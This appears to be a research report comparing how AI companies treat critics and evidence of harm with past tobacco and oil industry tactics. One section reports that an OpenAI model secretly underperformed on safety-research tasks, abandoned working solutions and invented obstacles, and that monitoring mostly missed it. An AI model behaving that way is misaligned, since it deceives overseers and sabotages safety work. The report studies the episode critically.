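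In 2002 the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to call themselves conservationists, because many Americans associated the word "environmentalist" with extremism. Luntz was advising politicians, not an oil company. "Alarmist", the most common label in climate politics, is harder to trace to a plan, because politicians, columnists and a few scientists used it independently.

The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that ExxonMobil had funded until 2006, went furthest. In May 2012 it put up a billboard near Chicago with a photograph of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with homemade bombs. The caption read, "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" Heartland took it down after about a day but still lost several corporate donors, including the insurer State Farm. Heartland called the billboard its own experiment, so it is evidence of how an ally of the industry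 acted, not of an oil company's plan.

### What the labels do

A label can move attention from an argument to the person making it. Andreessen does this openly in his essay, though he answers the argument first. He writes that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and asks what evidence would prove the believers wrong. He then says their position is so extreme that he will do something he normally wouldn't and "question their motives as well".

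Experiments suggest that questioning scientists' motives can make people doubt their claims. Ralph Barnes and colleagues (2018) showed people scientific claims, some followed by an attack on the evidence or on the scientist. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced belief in a claim about as much as criticising the evidence did. Calling safety researchers "paid" may therefore lead readers to doubt them without looking at their research. The finding is less informative about "cult", which suggests delusion more than greed.

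Labels can also group moderates with extremists. Andreessen's essay starts with people who think AI might kill everyone, but goes on to use "doomer" for people who worry about misinformation or expect AI to take jobs. These fears are much more common, and most people who hold them have never asked anyone to stop building AI.

Evidence on whether grouping moderate critics with radical ones hurts the moderates comes from other movements. Nadia Bashir and colleagues (2013) found that people thought of typical environmentalists as militant and eccentric, and were less willing to adopt behaviour that such activists recommended. But Brent Simpson and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that a movement's radical faction can increase support for its moderate one, because the moderates look reasonable by comparison. This effect depends on people being able to tell the factions apart, which gives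 opponents a reason to use one word for both. Neither study tested "doomer" or any other label about AI.

The labels might also deter politicians from taking up AI safety, but the evidence for this is weak. In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that super PACs would target Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, to warn other politicians. But the threat was campaign spending, not name-calling, and some of Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir rather than his views on AI.

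The labels did not prevent a surge of concern in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Attacks on "doomers" and effective altruists rose sharply immediately afterwards. According to Johnston, AI still grew more in importance to the public in a week than it had in the previous year, and many lawmakers called for regulation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter that ended that month. Concern might have grown further without the attacks, so the surge doesn't show that they had no effect. Trump's "HOAX" post also suggests that the labels may do more to harden the views of existing allies than to win over anyone else.

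### Linking critics to violence

Andreessen writes in his essay that AI risk believers are "already calling for physical violence", including air strikes on data centres. This has some basis. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting human extinction, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training powerful AI. The proposal is extreme, but Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce a treaty, not asking anyone to attack a company. Most people who want AI regulated have not proposed anything like it.

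The accusation became more serious in 2026, after attacks on Sam Altman's property. People associated with Leading the Future blamed critics' inflammatory language, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI, the super PAC's advocacy nonprofit, to two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb", which mocked critics, and "John Doomer", which posed as one. Two weeks before an attack on Altman, the "John Doomer" account had replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

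If Build American AI or its contractors ran "John Doomer" to discredit critics, they went further than Heartland, which used a real murderer rather than a fake persona. But some accounts of the episode claim more than the evidence supports. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* accuses the super PAC in its headline of funding the posts, while the text links the accounts only to people connected to the super PAC. The group also says Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon were among the few who spread the network's content, but sharing a post does not prove that someone wrote or paid for it.

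Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found in campaign finance records that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. This links the two organisations financially but doesn't establish who approved any particular post. The use of contractors makes that harder to establish. When Johnston had earlier caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics, Leading the Future replied, perhaps truthfully, that a vendor had acted without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

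Some officials may also be treating ordinary opponents as dangerous. Souresrafil (2026), in *The Security State's Newest Target*, relays the journalist Daniel Boguslaw's account of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres. According to Boguslaw, the reports' category of "anti-tech extremism" is broad enough to cover people who object to a data centre at a council meeting. This account is second-hand, and nothing in it suggests that an AI company asked for the category.

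### Linking critics to hidden funders

Sacks based his "Doomer Industrial Complex" on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that work on AI risk. Roytburg reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a handful of donors have given more than $1 billion to this work. The donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud at his crypto exchange FTX. Moskovitz's organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

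Donors do fund warnings about AI, and it is fair to ask what they want. Moskovitz, Tallinn and FTX all invested in Anthropic in its early years, so some of the people paying for these warnings also stood to gain from a company that issues them. Those investments are a reasonable ground for suspicion, but they also weaken the claim that these donors want to stop AI altogether.

Wealthy supporters also spend money on elections. Transformer found that three-quarters of Bores's campaign donations came from outside New York, largely from rich people who care about AI safety. As of the end of 2025, a single Anthropic employee had provided all the money for one super PAC supporting him.

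But Sacks went much further, concluding that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Ipsos had found almost the same gap, 78% to 35%, in a survey published in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and most of the publicity that Sacks blames. Between the two polls, American opinion became, if anything, slightly more favourable.

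Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about most. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "a top down one", but Adelstein thinks it is "more fragmented and less sinister" because many groups on the map share a vocabulary without working together.

In October 2025, Sacks and Kwon separately suggested that some safety groups were serving themselves or billionaires, according to Zeff (2025) in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. The groups told Zeff that this was an attempt to intimidate them.

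### Labels from people with no stake, and from critics

Some people use these labels because they believe them. Johnston found that several of the busiest accounts attacking AI safety had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, both critics of AI companies, coined the acronym "TESCREAL" in 2023 for overlapping belief systems that include effective altruism and several kinds of techno-utopianism. Like "doomer," the term groups together people who disagree about many things.

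Critics also apply the label "cult" to the industry. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses it for people who expect superintelligence, including those racing to build it. So the word alone is not a sign of industry influence.

Opponents of the AI super PACs also attack people's motives. QuitGPT, the boycott campaign behind *Bleeding the Future*, says it has no higher priority than making Leading the Future "toxic", and says "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. Brockman and Lonsdale funded it, but OpenAI says it gave the super PAC no money and doesn't direct it. QuitGPT has treated a donor's gift as proof that a company controls the super PAC, which is close to what Sacks did with Moskovitz.

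QuitGPT has a better case than Sacks. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, and congressional staff routinely treat its wishes as OpenAI's. Build American AI's director called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter, though OpenAI denies funding the group. Public First has presented its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

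### What would show coordination

Andreessen's essay shows that an AI investor has tried to discredit critics. It is much less certain that companies and investors did so together.

Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts by keyword and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after Coxon resigned. The most active accounts included those of Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and people around Sacks's podcast. This is good evidence that people with industry ties spread the labels. But they were all reacting to the same news, so the timing doesn't show that they planned the attacks. Johnston also looked for accounts that were already promoting this message, so the count can't show how much of the criticism came from people with industry ties.

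Payments to influencers are stronger evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from the same watchdog, traced posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays for clicks and sign-ups. The influencers' links passed through a tracking address that only Urban Legend seems to use. At least two dozen of the firm's campaigns concerned AI, and some promoted articles attacking "AI doomers". Most posts gave no sign of being paid for. One was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

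However, the tracking links identify only the marketing firm, not its client. Many of the articles attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". OpenAI's president would have had little reason to pay for that, so Urban Legend was probably working for several clients with different aims. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

Any of the following would be much better evidence of a planned campaign:

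- a contract in which an AI company or investor pays for posts that call critics doomers or a cult
- talking points that several speakers received before they began using the same phrases
- polling that a company or super PAC ran to find the most damaging label, as the coal and electricity companies tested their advertisements in 1991
- messages showing who approved the "John Doomer" posts, and whether anyone at Leading the Future knew about them

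## Whether AI companies hide or dispute known harm

Insulting critics does less harm if the critics are wrong. The most damaging evidence against tobacco and oil companies showed that their own scientists agreed with the critics while executives told the public the science was unsettled.

### What tobacco and oil companies knew

The cigarette companies wrote in their "Frank Statement" of January 1954, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." The year before, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that studies of patients tended to confirm a link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer.

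Teague's survey doesn't prove that the executives were lying in 1954. An industry lawyer later recalled that many of them expected the cancer claims to turn out false, and Teague himself called the animal experiments inconclusive. The evidence is much stronger for later years. In 1958, a British American Tobacco scientist who had visited leading researchers in North America reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962, Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote that much of the company's data on cigarette smoke remained unpublished, partly because it concerned carcinogens.

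The tobacco companies' public position barely changed. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, described their strategy over the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". As late as 1998, the chairman of Philip Morris said he didn't know whether anyone had died from smoking.

For oil, researchers can compare what a company's scientists predicted with how the climate later changed. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 published papers by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of these, mostly with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

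The study counted a projection as accurate if it matched observed warming up to 2019 within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 (83%) passed. Two further counts, which adjusted for wrong guesses about future greenhouse gas levels, both came to 75%.

The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as those from academic and government models of the period. Supran and his co-authors also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% means perfect agreement with observations and zero means no better than assuming temperatures would stay the same. The company's own models averaged 72%, while the projections James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

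In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand climate change well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about its main causes.

Exxon did not keep all of this research secret, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were papers in scientific publications that anyone could read. The company's fault was telling the public something that its own results contradicted. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but other researchers can repeat their comparison of the projections with the temperature record.

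An AI company would match these cases only if it had good evidence of a harm and then denied it, played it down or kept it from the public. Disputing someone else's forecast would not be enough.

### When a call for more evidence is a way to delay

Few AI companies flatly deny that AI carries risks. Opponents of regulation more often argue that governments should wait for better evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) connects this argument to a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Those industries paid for biased science that cast doubt on a danger, then argued that there was too much doubt to act.

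The paper includes a guessing game with three quotations that urge caution. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against a California AI safety bill. The quotations sound alike, but the doctor's caution was unreasonable because the Surgeon General had already reviewed the evidence on smoking. The same words can be sensible when the evidence does not yet exist.

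Casper and colleagues have a better argument, which holds even if everyone is sincere. A government that waits for proof will wait longest to act on the harms that are hardest to see. AI companies know the most about their systems and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented accident leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded.

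The paper proposes separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by forbidding the release of certain models. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register models, assess risks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. The paper accepts that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but considers it a poor reason to postpone a process rule, because that rule would produce the missing evidence.

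One counterargument is that evidence about the worst AI risks is uncertain. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have no stake in an AI company, wrote in 2024 that there was no past data with which to calibrate estimates of risk from human-level AI. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, whose firm does have a stake, wrote the same year that the debate still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. They have a valid point, which the tobacco companies did not have by 1964, because nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. A strict rule based on a bad forecast could also do harm.

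One way to judge a call for more evidence is by whether the person making it supports rules that would produce some. Andreessen Horowitz does badly on this test because the disclosures in its roadmap leave out safety test results. Narayanan, Rishi Bommasani (a frequent co-author of Kapoor's) and 15 others did better in a 2024 article that called for incident reporting and model testing, though they did not say what regulators should require. Five of the 17, including Meta's vice-president for AI research, had company ties that the article did not list. It should have disclosed those ties, though they don't refute it.

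*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. This is some evidence that AI companies are not flooding regulators with favourable studies. But Tran and colleagues could not count what companies tell officials in private, and businesses that cite little evidence may be relying on assertion instead.

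### Research money

The Council for Tobacco Research gave scientists a lot of money to study things other than smoking. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of its grantees said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. The council could still point to the grants as proof that the companies cared about finding out whether smoking was harmful.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared this history with technology companies' support for universities. They looked up every research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and recorded grants, student fellowships and jobs from 14 large technology companies. Their data end in 2020, before Anthropic existed and before the other companies now at the centre of the AI debate had much money to give.

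Later studies have counted papers with industry ties rather than researchers with them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences for corporate funders. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for authors employed by companies in research on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) made the most thorough check, tracing each author's recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but it covered social media research, not AI.

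| Study | Who or what it covers | Tie to a company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Professors with known funding | A grant or award at any time | 52% |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Professors with known funding | A grant, student funding or a job at any time | 84% |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | AI conference papers, 2022 | A company among the paper's funders | 9% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers, 2024 | An author employed by a company | More than a third |
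| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media papers in leading journals | An author's recent funding, job or collaboration | 49% |

The shares differ so much mainly because the studies count different things. The first row permanently counts a professor who took one grant in 2008, while the third row counts a paper only if its own acknowledgements name a company. The first two rows also leave out more than 100 professors whose funding was unknown. The conference figure rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020. It then fell, possibly because companies had begun to publish more through their own channels.

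None of these figures shows that money changed a result. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intended to influence academia, because nobody has forced those companies to open their files. They think funding distorts research whatever the funder intends. The strongest document they cite is a leak from Google, in which the company told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" when writing about certain topics. The leak is direct evidence that Google shaped how its staff presented their findings, but not that it suppressed a known danger.

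Company ties may have more effect on which questions researchers ask. In the social media papers, ties were unusually common in work on why people share false headlines and unusually rare in work on how the platforms operate. This pattern would suit a company that wanted to blame users, but it could also reflect which data the platforms were willing to share. Fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a different imbalance in AI, where corporate researchers concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias.

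Funding research to get favorable findings or prolong doubt is a separate tactic from hiding harm. AI companies are graded "partial" on it because their payments for research are well documented but the purpose of those payments is not.

### Extreme risks

Leading AI companies warn of possible catastrophe far more often than they deny it, and some critics consider these warnings a strategy in themselves. It is harder to tell whether the companies also publish specific findings that make their own products look unsafe.

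On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described it as improving AI's capabilities. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The company admitted that its monitoring systems had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

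This is close to the opposite of what Reynolds did with Rodgman's data. The report might help OpenAI's reputation among safety researchers, but it hardly seems like advertising, because OpenAI is telling customers that a product may do a bad job without any obvious sign. Still, a company that chooses what to disclose can leave out something worse, so even many frank reports cannot show that nothing is missing.

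Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

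Nobody has identified a danger that OpenAI was trying to hide by firing the three employees, so the episode is weak evidence of concealment. Its effect on whether other staff speak up may matter more, because the tobacco companies' secrets came out partly through insiders. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

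Anthropic withheld evidence about how fast its models were improving. The company gave METR access to internal data, and on 5 November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, this evidence could help other developers speed up too. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

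The stated reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell the difference. Anthropic differs from the tobacco companies in that an independent group saw the evidence and published a conclusion that embarrassed the company. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected of future models.

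### Jobs, electricity and children

Companies are more guarded about harms that people say AI is already causing. The most serious complaint concerns OpenAI's economic research team. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the team in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that it was under pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Gizmodo adds that OpenAI had reportedly become more reluctant to publish negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Both articles rely on a *WIRED* report, whose sources said at least one other team member had also left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as point out problems.

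In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had stopped or sidelined several research projects, including work on AI's environmental effects, ChatGPT's influence on people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. The *Times* attributed this to several anonymous sources.

If the report is accurate, OpenAI avoided learning about some possible harms, which is different from learning about them and lying. The Council for Tobacco Research similarly avoided awkward questions. But all companies drop research projects, and without the proposals or Lehane's messages, it is impossible to tell whether he feared the answers or thought the work was a poor use of money.

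In public, Lehane disputes the gloomiest forecasts. Fortune (2026) quotes him rejecting both the "doomers" and, at the other extreme, the people who promise "beachside homes" for everyone. A survey of 6,000 executives published that February gave him some support, since the vast majority said AI had made little difference to their operations. But AI's effect so far is weak evidence of what more capable systems will do.

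AI companies have no common position on jobs. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. OpenAI's 2026 paper on industrial policy proposed higher taxes on capital gains and a public wealth fund to support people through disruption to work. Tech Policy Press criticised the same paper for offering the benefits of new energy infrastructure to poor communities despite evidence that they bear its most direct costs. This criticism concerns selective emphasis, which is common in corporate writing.

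AI companies have mostly responded to complaints about electricity with promises. In early 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would pay enough to keep their data centres from raising other people's bills. A company that makes such a promise is at least conceding that the worry is reasonable. Regulators and customers can check whether it keeps the promise by looking at utility rates, without needing leaked company documents.

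On children and mental health, the closest parallel to the tobacco files comes from Meta, though it concerns social media rather than AI. In court filings made public in November 2025, American school districts alleged that Meta stopped an internal study in 2020 after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. According to the filings, one employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies did. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

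OpenAI has been more open about its chatbot. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. In court, however, it has denied that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued the company. A defendant is entitled to contest causation, and the estimate does not show that ChatGPT made anyone's distress worse. Publishing the estimate is therefore compatible with denying causation, and neither amounts to hiding a known harm.

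| Harm | Company | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks | OpenAI | Published damaging findings about its own model; no hidden finding has surfaced | Absent |
| Extreme risks | Anthropic | Redacted evidence on acceleration, and an earlier report understated it | Partial |
| Jobs and environment | OpenAI | Former and unnamed staff say it held back or dropped research | Partial |
| Electricity bills | Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | Promised to cover added costs; no contrary internal finding is public | Absent |
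| Children and mental health | Meta | Allegedly stopped a study that found harm, but from social media | Partial |
| Children and mental health | OpenAI | Denies liability but published figures on users at risk | Absent |

Anthropic's grade for extreme risks is worse than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic gave METR access. Outsiders know about Anthropic's redactions because it let someone see the redacted material, whereas a company that refused all access would have given reviewers nothing to grade.

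Legal risk may explain much of why companies treat extreme risks differently from present harms. A bereaved parent can sue now and use a company's own research as evidence, but nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that, for this reason, warns companies against writing down dangers. AI companies that follow it may never produce an archive like the tobacco industry's, even if some of their staff know just as much about the dangers.

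## What the industry would likely do if stigma grew

A lawsuit costs a company money, while stigma can also make it harder to hire staff, raise capital and find politicians who will accept its donations. Americans became much more hostile to AI during 2026, but not all of that hostility is stigma, and companies can respond to some of it without fighting anyone.

### Three kinds of hostility

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Asked why, half of the opponents of data centres mentioned the resources data centres use, such as water and electricity. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Concerns about AI itself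 accounted for most of the rest.

Someone can have most of these objections and still admire the people who build AI. Companies could also address many of the objections by paying for their own power or choosing other sites.

In November, voters acted on this dislike by siding against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. These places may not be typical, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But an NBC exit poll found that 76% of voters would oppose a data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

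Distrust of the companies is a different complaint. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll report published in September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Most still did not want AI development to stop. Given four options, 47% chose slowing it down and 30% chose halting powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. A company could win back some of these people by accepting outside checks, because 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

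Moral rejection of building superintelligence is the hardest of the three to measure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters conducted that month by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, but 61% also expected people to keep little or no control over such a system. Some opponents may therefore object because they expect the system to be unsafe, which evidence could change, rather than because they think the work is shameful.

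The nearest thing to public condemnation came on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's IPO. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signers include Nobel laureates and Bill McKibben, who co-founded the divestment group 350.org. But they also include Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The signers can hardly all think that building powerful AI is disgraceful, but they all object to Anthropic's claim to be the safe AI company.

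The statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, but Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*). One day was too short for the statement to change many investors' minds, but they had heard warnings about AI for years, and funding an AI company clearly carries no stigma on Wall Street.

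Taking AI money is much riskier for a politician, because rivals can campaign against it, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah and Annie Andrews did in South Carolina with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates of both parties rushing to distance themselves from data centres that their own leaders had courted. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had promoted data centres but ordered a halt to their permits in September. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium.

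State legislators have also shifted away from offering incentives for data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of recent bills on data centres created or increased incentives, down from 32% in the previous set.

### How tobacco and oil companies responded to stigma

As smoking restrictions spread in the late 1980s, R.J. Reynolds helped smokers form local groups to oppose them. In 1993 Philip Morris paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to launch the National Smokers Alliance, which recruited in bars and claimed about three million members. The alliance described smoking bans as an attack on ordinary people's freedom. Stigma best explains this tactic, because few people still believed the companies, while many smokers sincerely resented being treated as outcasts. The alliance closed in 1999.

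That year Philip Morris tried to make itself respectable. It reportedly gave $75 million to charity and spent $100 million advertising its good works. In October it acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, and the next year it began saying it could accept some federal regulation. The parent company later changed its name to Altria as part of the same effort. The company was also facing jurors in lawsuits, so stigma was only one of its reasons.

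Protesters at Standing Rock in North Dakota temporarily stopped work on the Dakota Access Pipeline. In May 2017 Oklahoma made trespassing on "critical infrastructure" a felony and set fines of up to $1 million for organisations that conspired in it, The Intercept (2019) reported. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill cited the North Dakota protests, according to Bolts' *A Weapon by the State to Silence Our Voices*. Many states then copied a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for state lawmakers. ExxonMobil and Shell have funded ALEC, according to the Brennan Center.

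By October 2025, ICNL's *US Protest Law Tracker* listed 66 infrastructure protest bills in Congress and 28 states. Some apply to more than the person who trespasses. Under Alabama's 2022 law, for example, a nonprofit that helped organise a protest could be liable if someone there crossed onto a pipeline site. In 2018, police in Louisiana arrested protesters who had the owner's permission to be on private land, according to testimony published by the House Oversight Democrats.

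These laws are weak evidence about stigma because they followed protests that delayed construction, and an industry with a good reputation might have asked for them too. Courts also limit such laws. Sierra Club's *States Are Criminalizing Environmental Protest* describes a 2019 free speech suit that forced South Dakota to stop enforcing three of them.

The anti-boycott laws that followed the divestment campaign are a much clearer response to stigma. Under a 2021 Texas law, the state comptroller publishes a list of financial firms that boycott energy companies. State pension funds must generally sell their holdings in the listed firms, and companies seeking larger state contracts must declare that they don't boycott energy companies. In 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, the largest fund manager on the list. The comptroller removed BlackRock from the list the next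 year, after it left two climate alliances.

The economists Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov found that five large banks stopped underwriting Texas municipal bonds after this law and a similar one on guns took effect. They estimated that cities and other public borrowers paid at least $300 million more in interest on the debt they issued in the first eight months. A state could make the same mistake to protect AI companies, but only if banks were refusing to lend to them.

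### Mild regulation and quieter money

Each possible next step is more likely if stigma has provoked it before, if AI companies' circumstances favor it, and if there are already signs of it. Accepting mild regulation best meets these criteria. Philip Morris did so when its reputation was very poor. Polls show that AI rules are popular, so opposing all of them would hurt the industry politically, and a light federal law could also override stricter state laws. Andreessen Horowitz has already published a list of disclosures it would accept.

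Companies will probably concede most on data centres, where dislike is widest and the remedy is mainly money. Pennsylvania now requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent before the state grants a permit, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Such rules can be expensive, but they don't restrict what a company's models can do. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to cover the extra power costs their data centres cause.

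Advertising is a cheaper way to look respectable. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technology and Mid-term Exams* reports that Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft began large marketing campaigns as opposition to data centres grew.

Political money is also likely to become harder to trace. Tobacco companies worked through other groups once their own names became a handicap, and AI donors have the same reason to do so if candidates can win votes by attacking them. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, already doesn't have to name its donors. It ran advertisements for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the group "went big in Ohio", where voters then approved a series of restrictions.

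Greg Brockman's decision to stop giving to Leading the Future could mean that donors are moving to less visible groups or that some are giving up on politics. Nvidia has meanwhile moved towards disclosure by setting up an employee-funded political action committee, which must report its donations.

### Limits on liability

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies sought protection from lawsuits mainly because they were being sued. But stigma can make that protection more urgent, because jurors who despise a company may award larger damages against it.

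AI companies increasingly face the same problem. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over his death, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report new suits in November 2026 over loss of control of AI systems. Anthropic now also has public shareholders who could lose money from a large verdict. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, which would have shielded AI developers from some suits over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals using their products. In return, developers would have had to publish technical details about their models.

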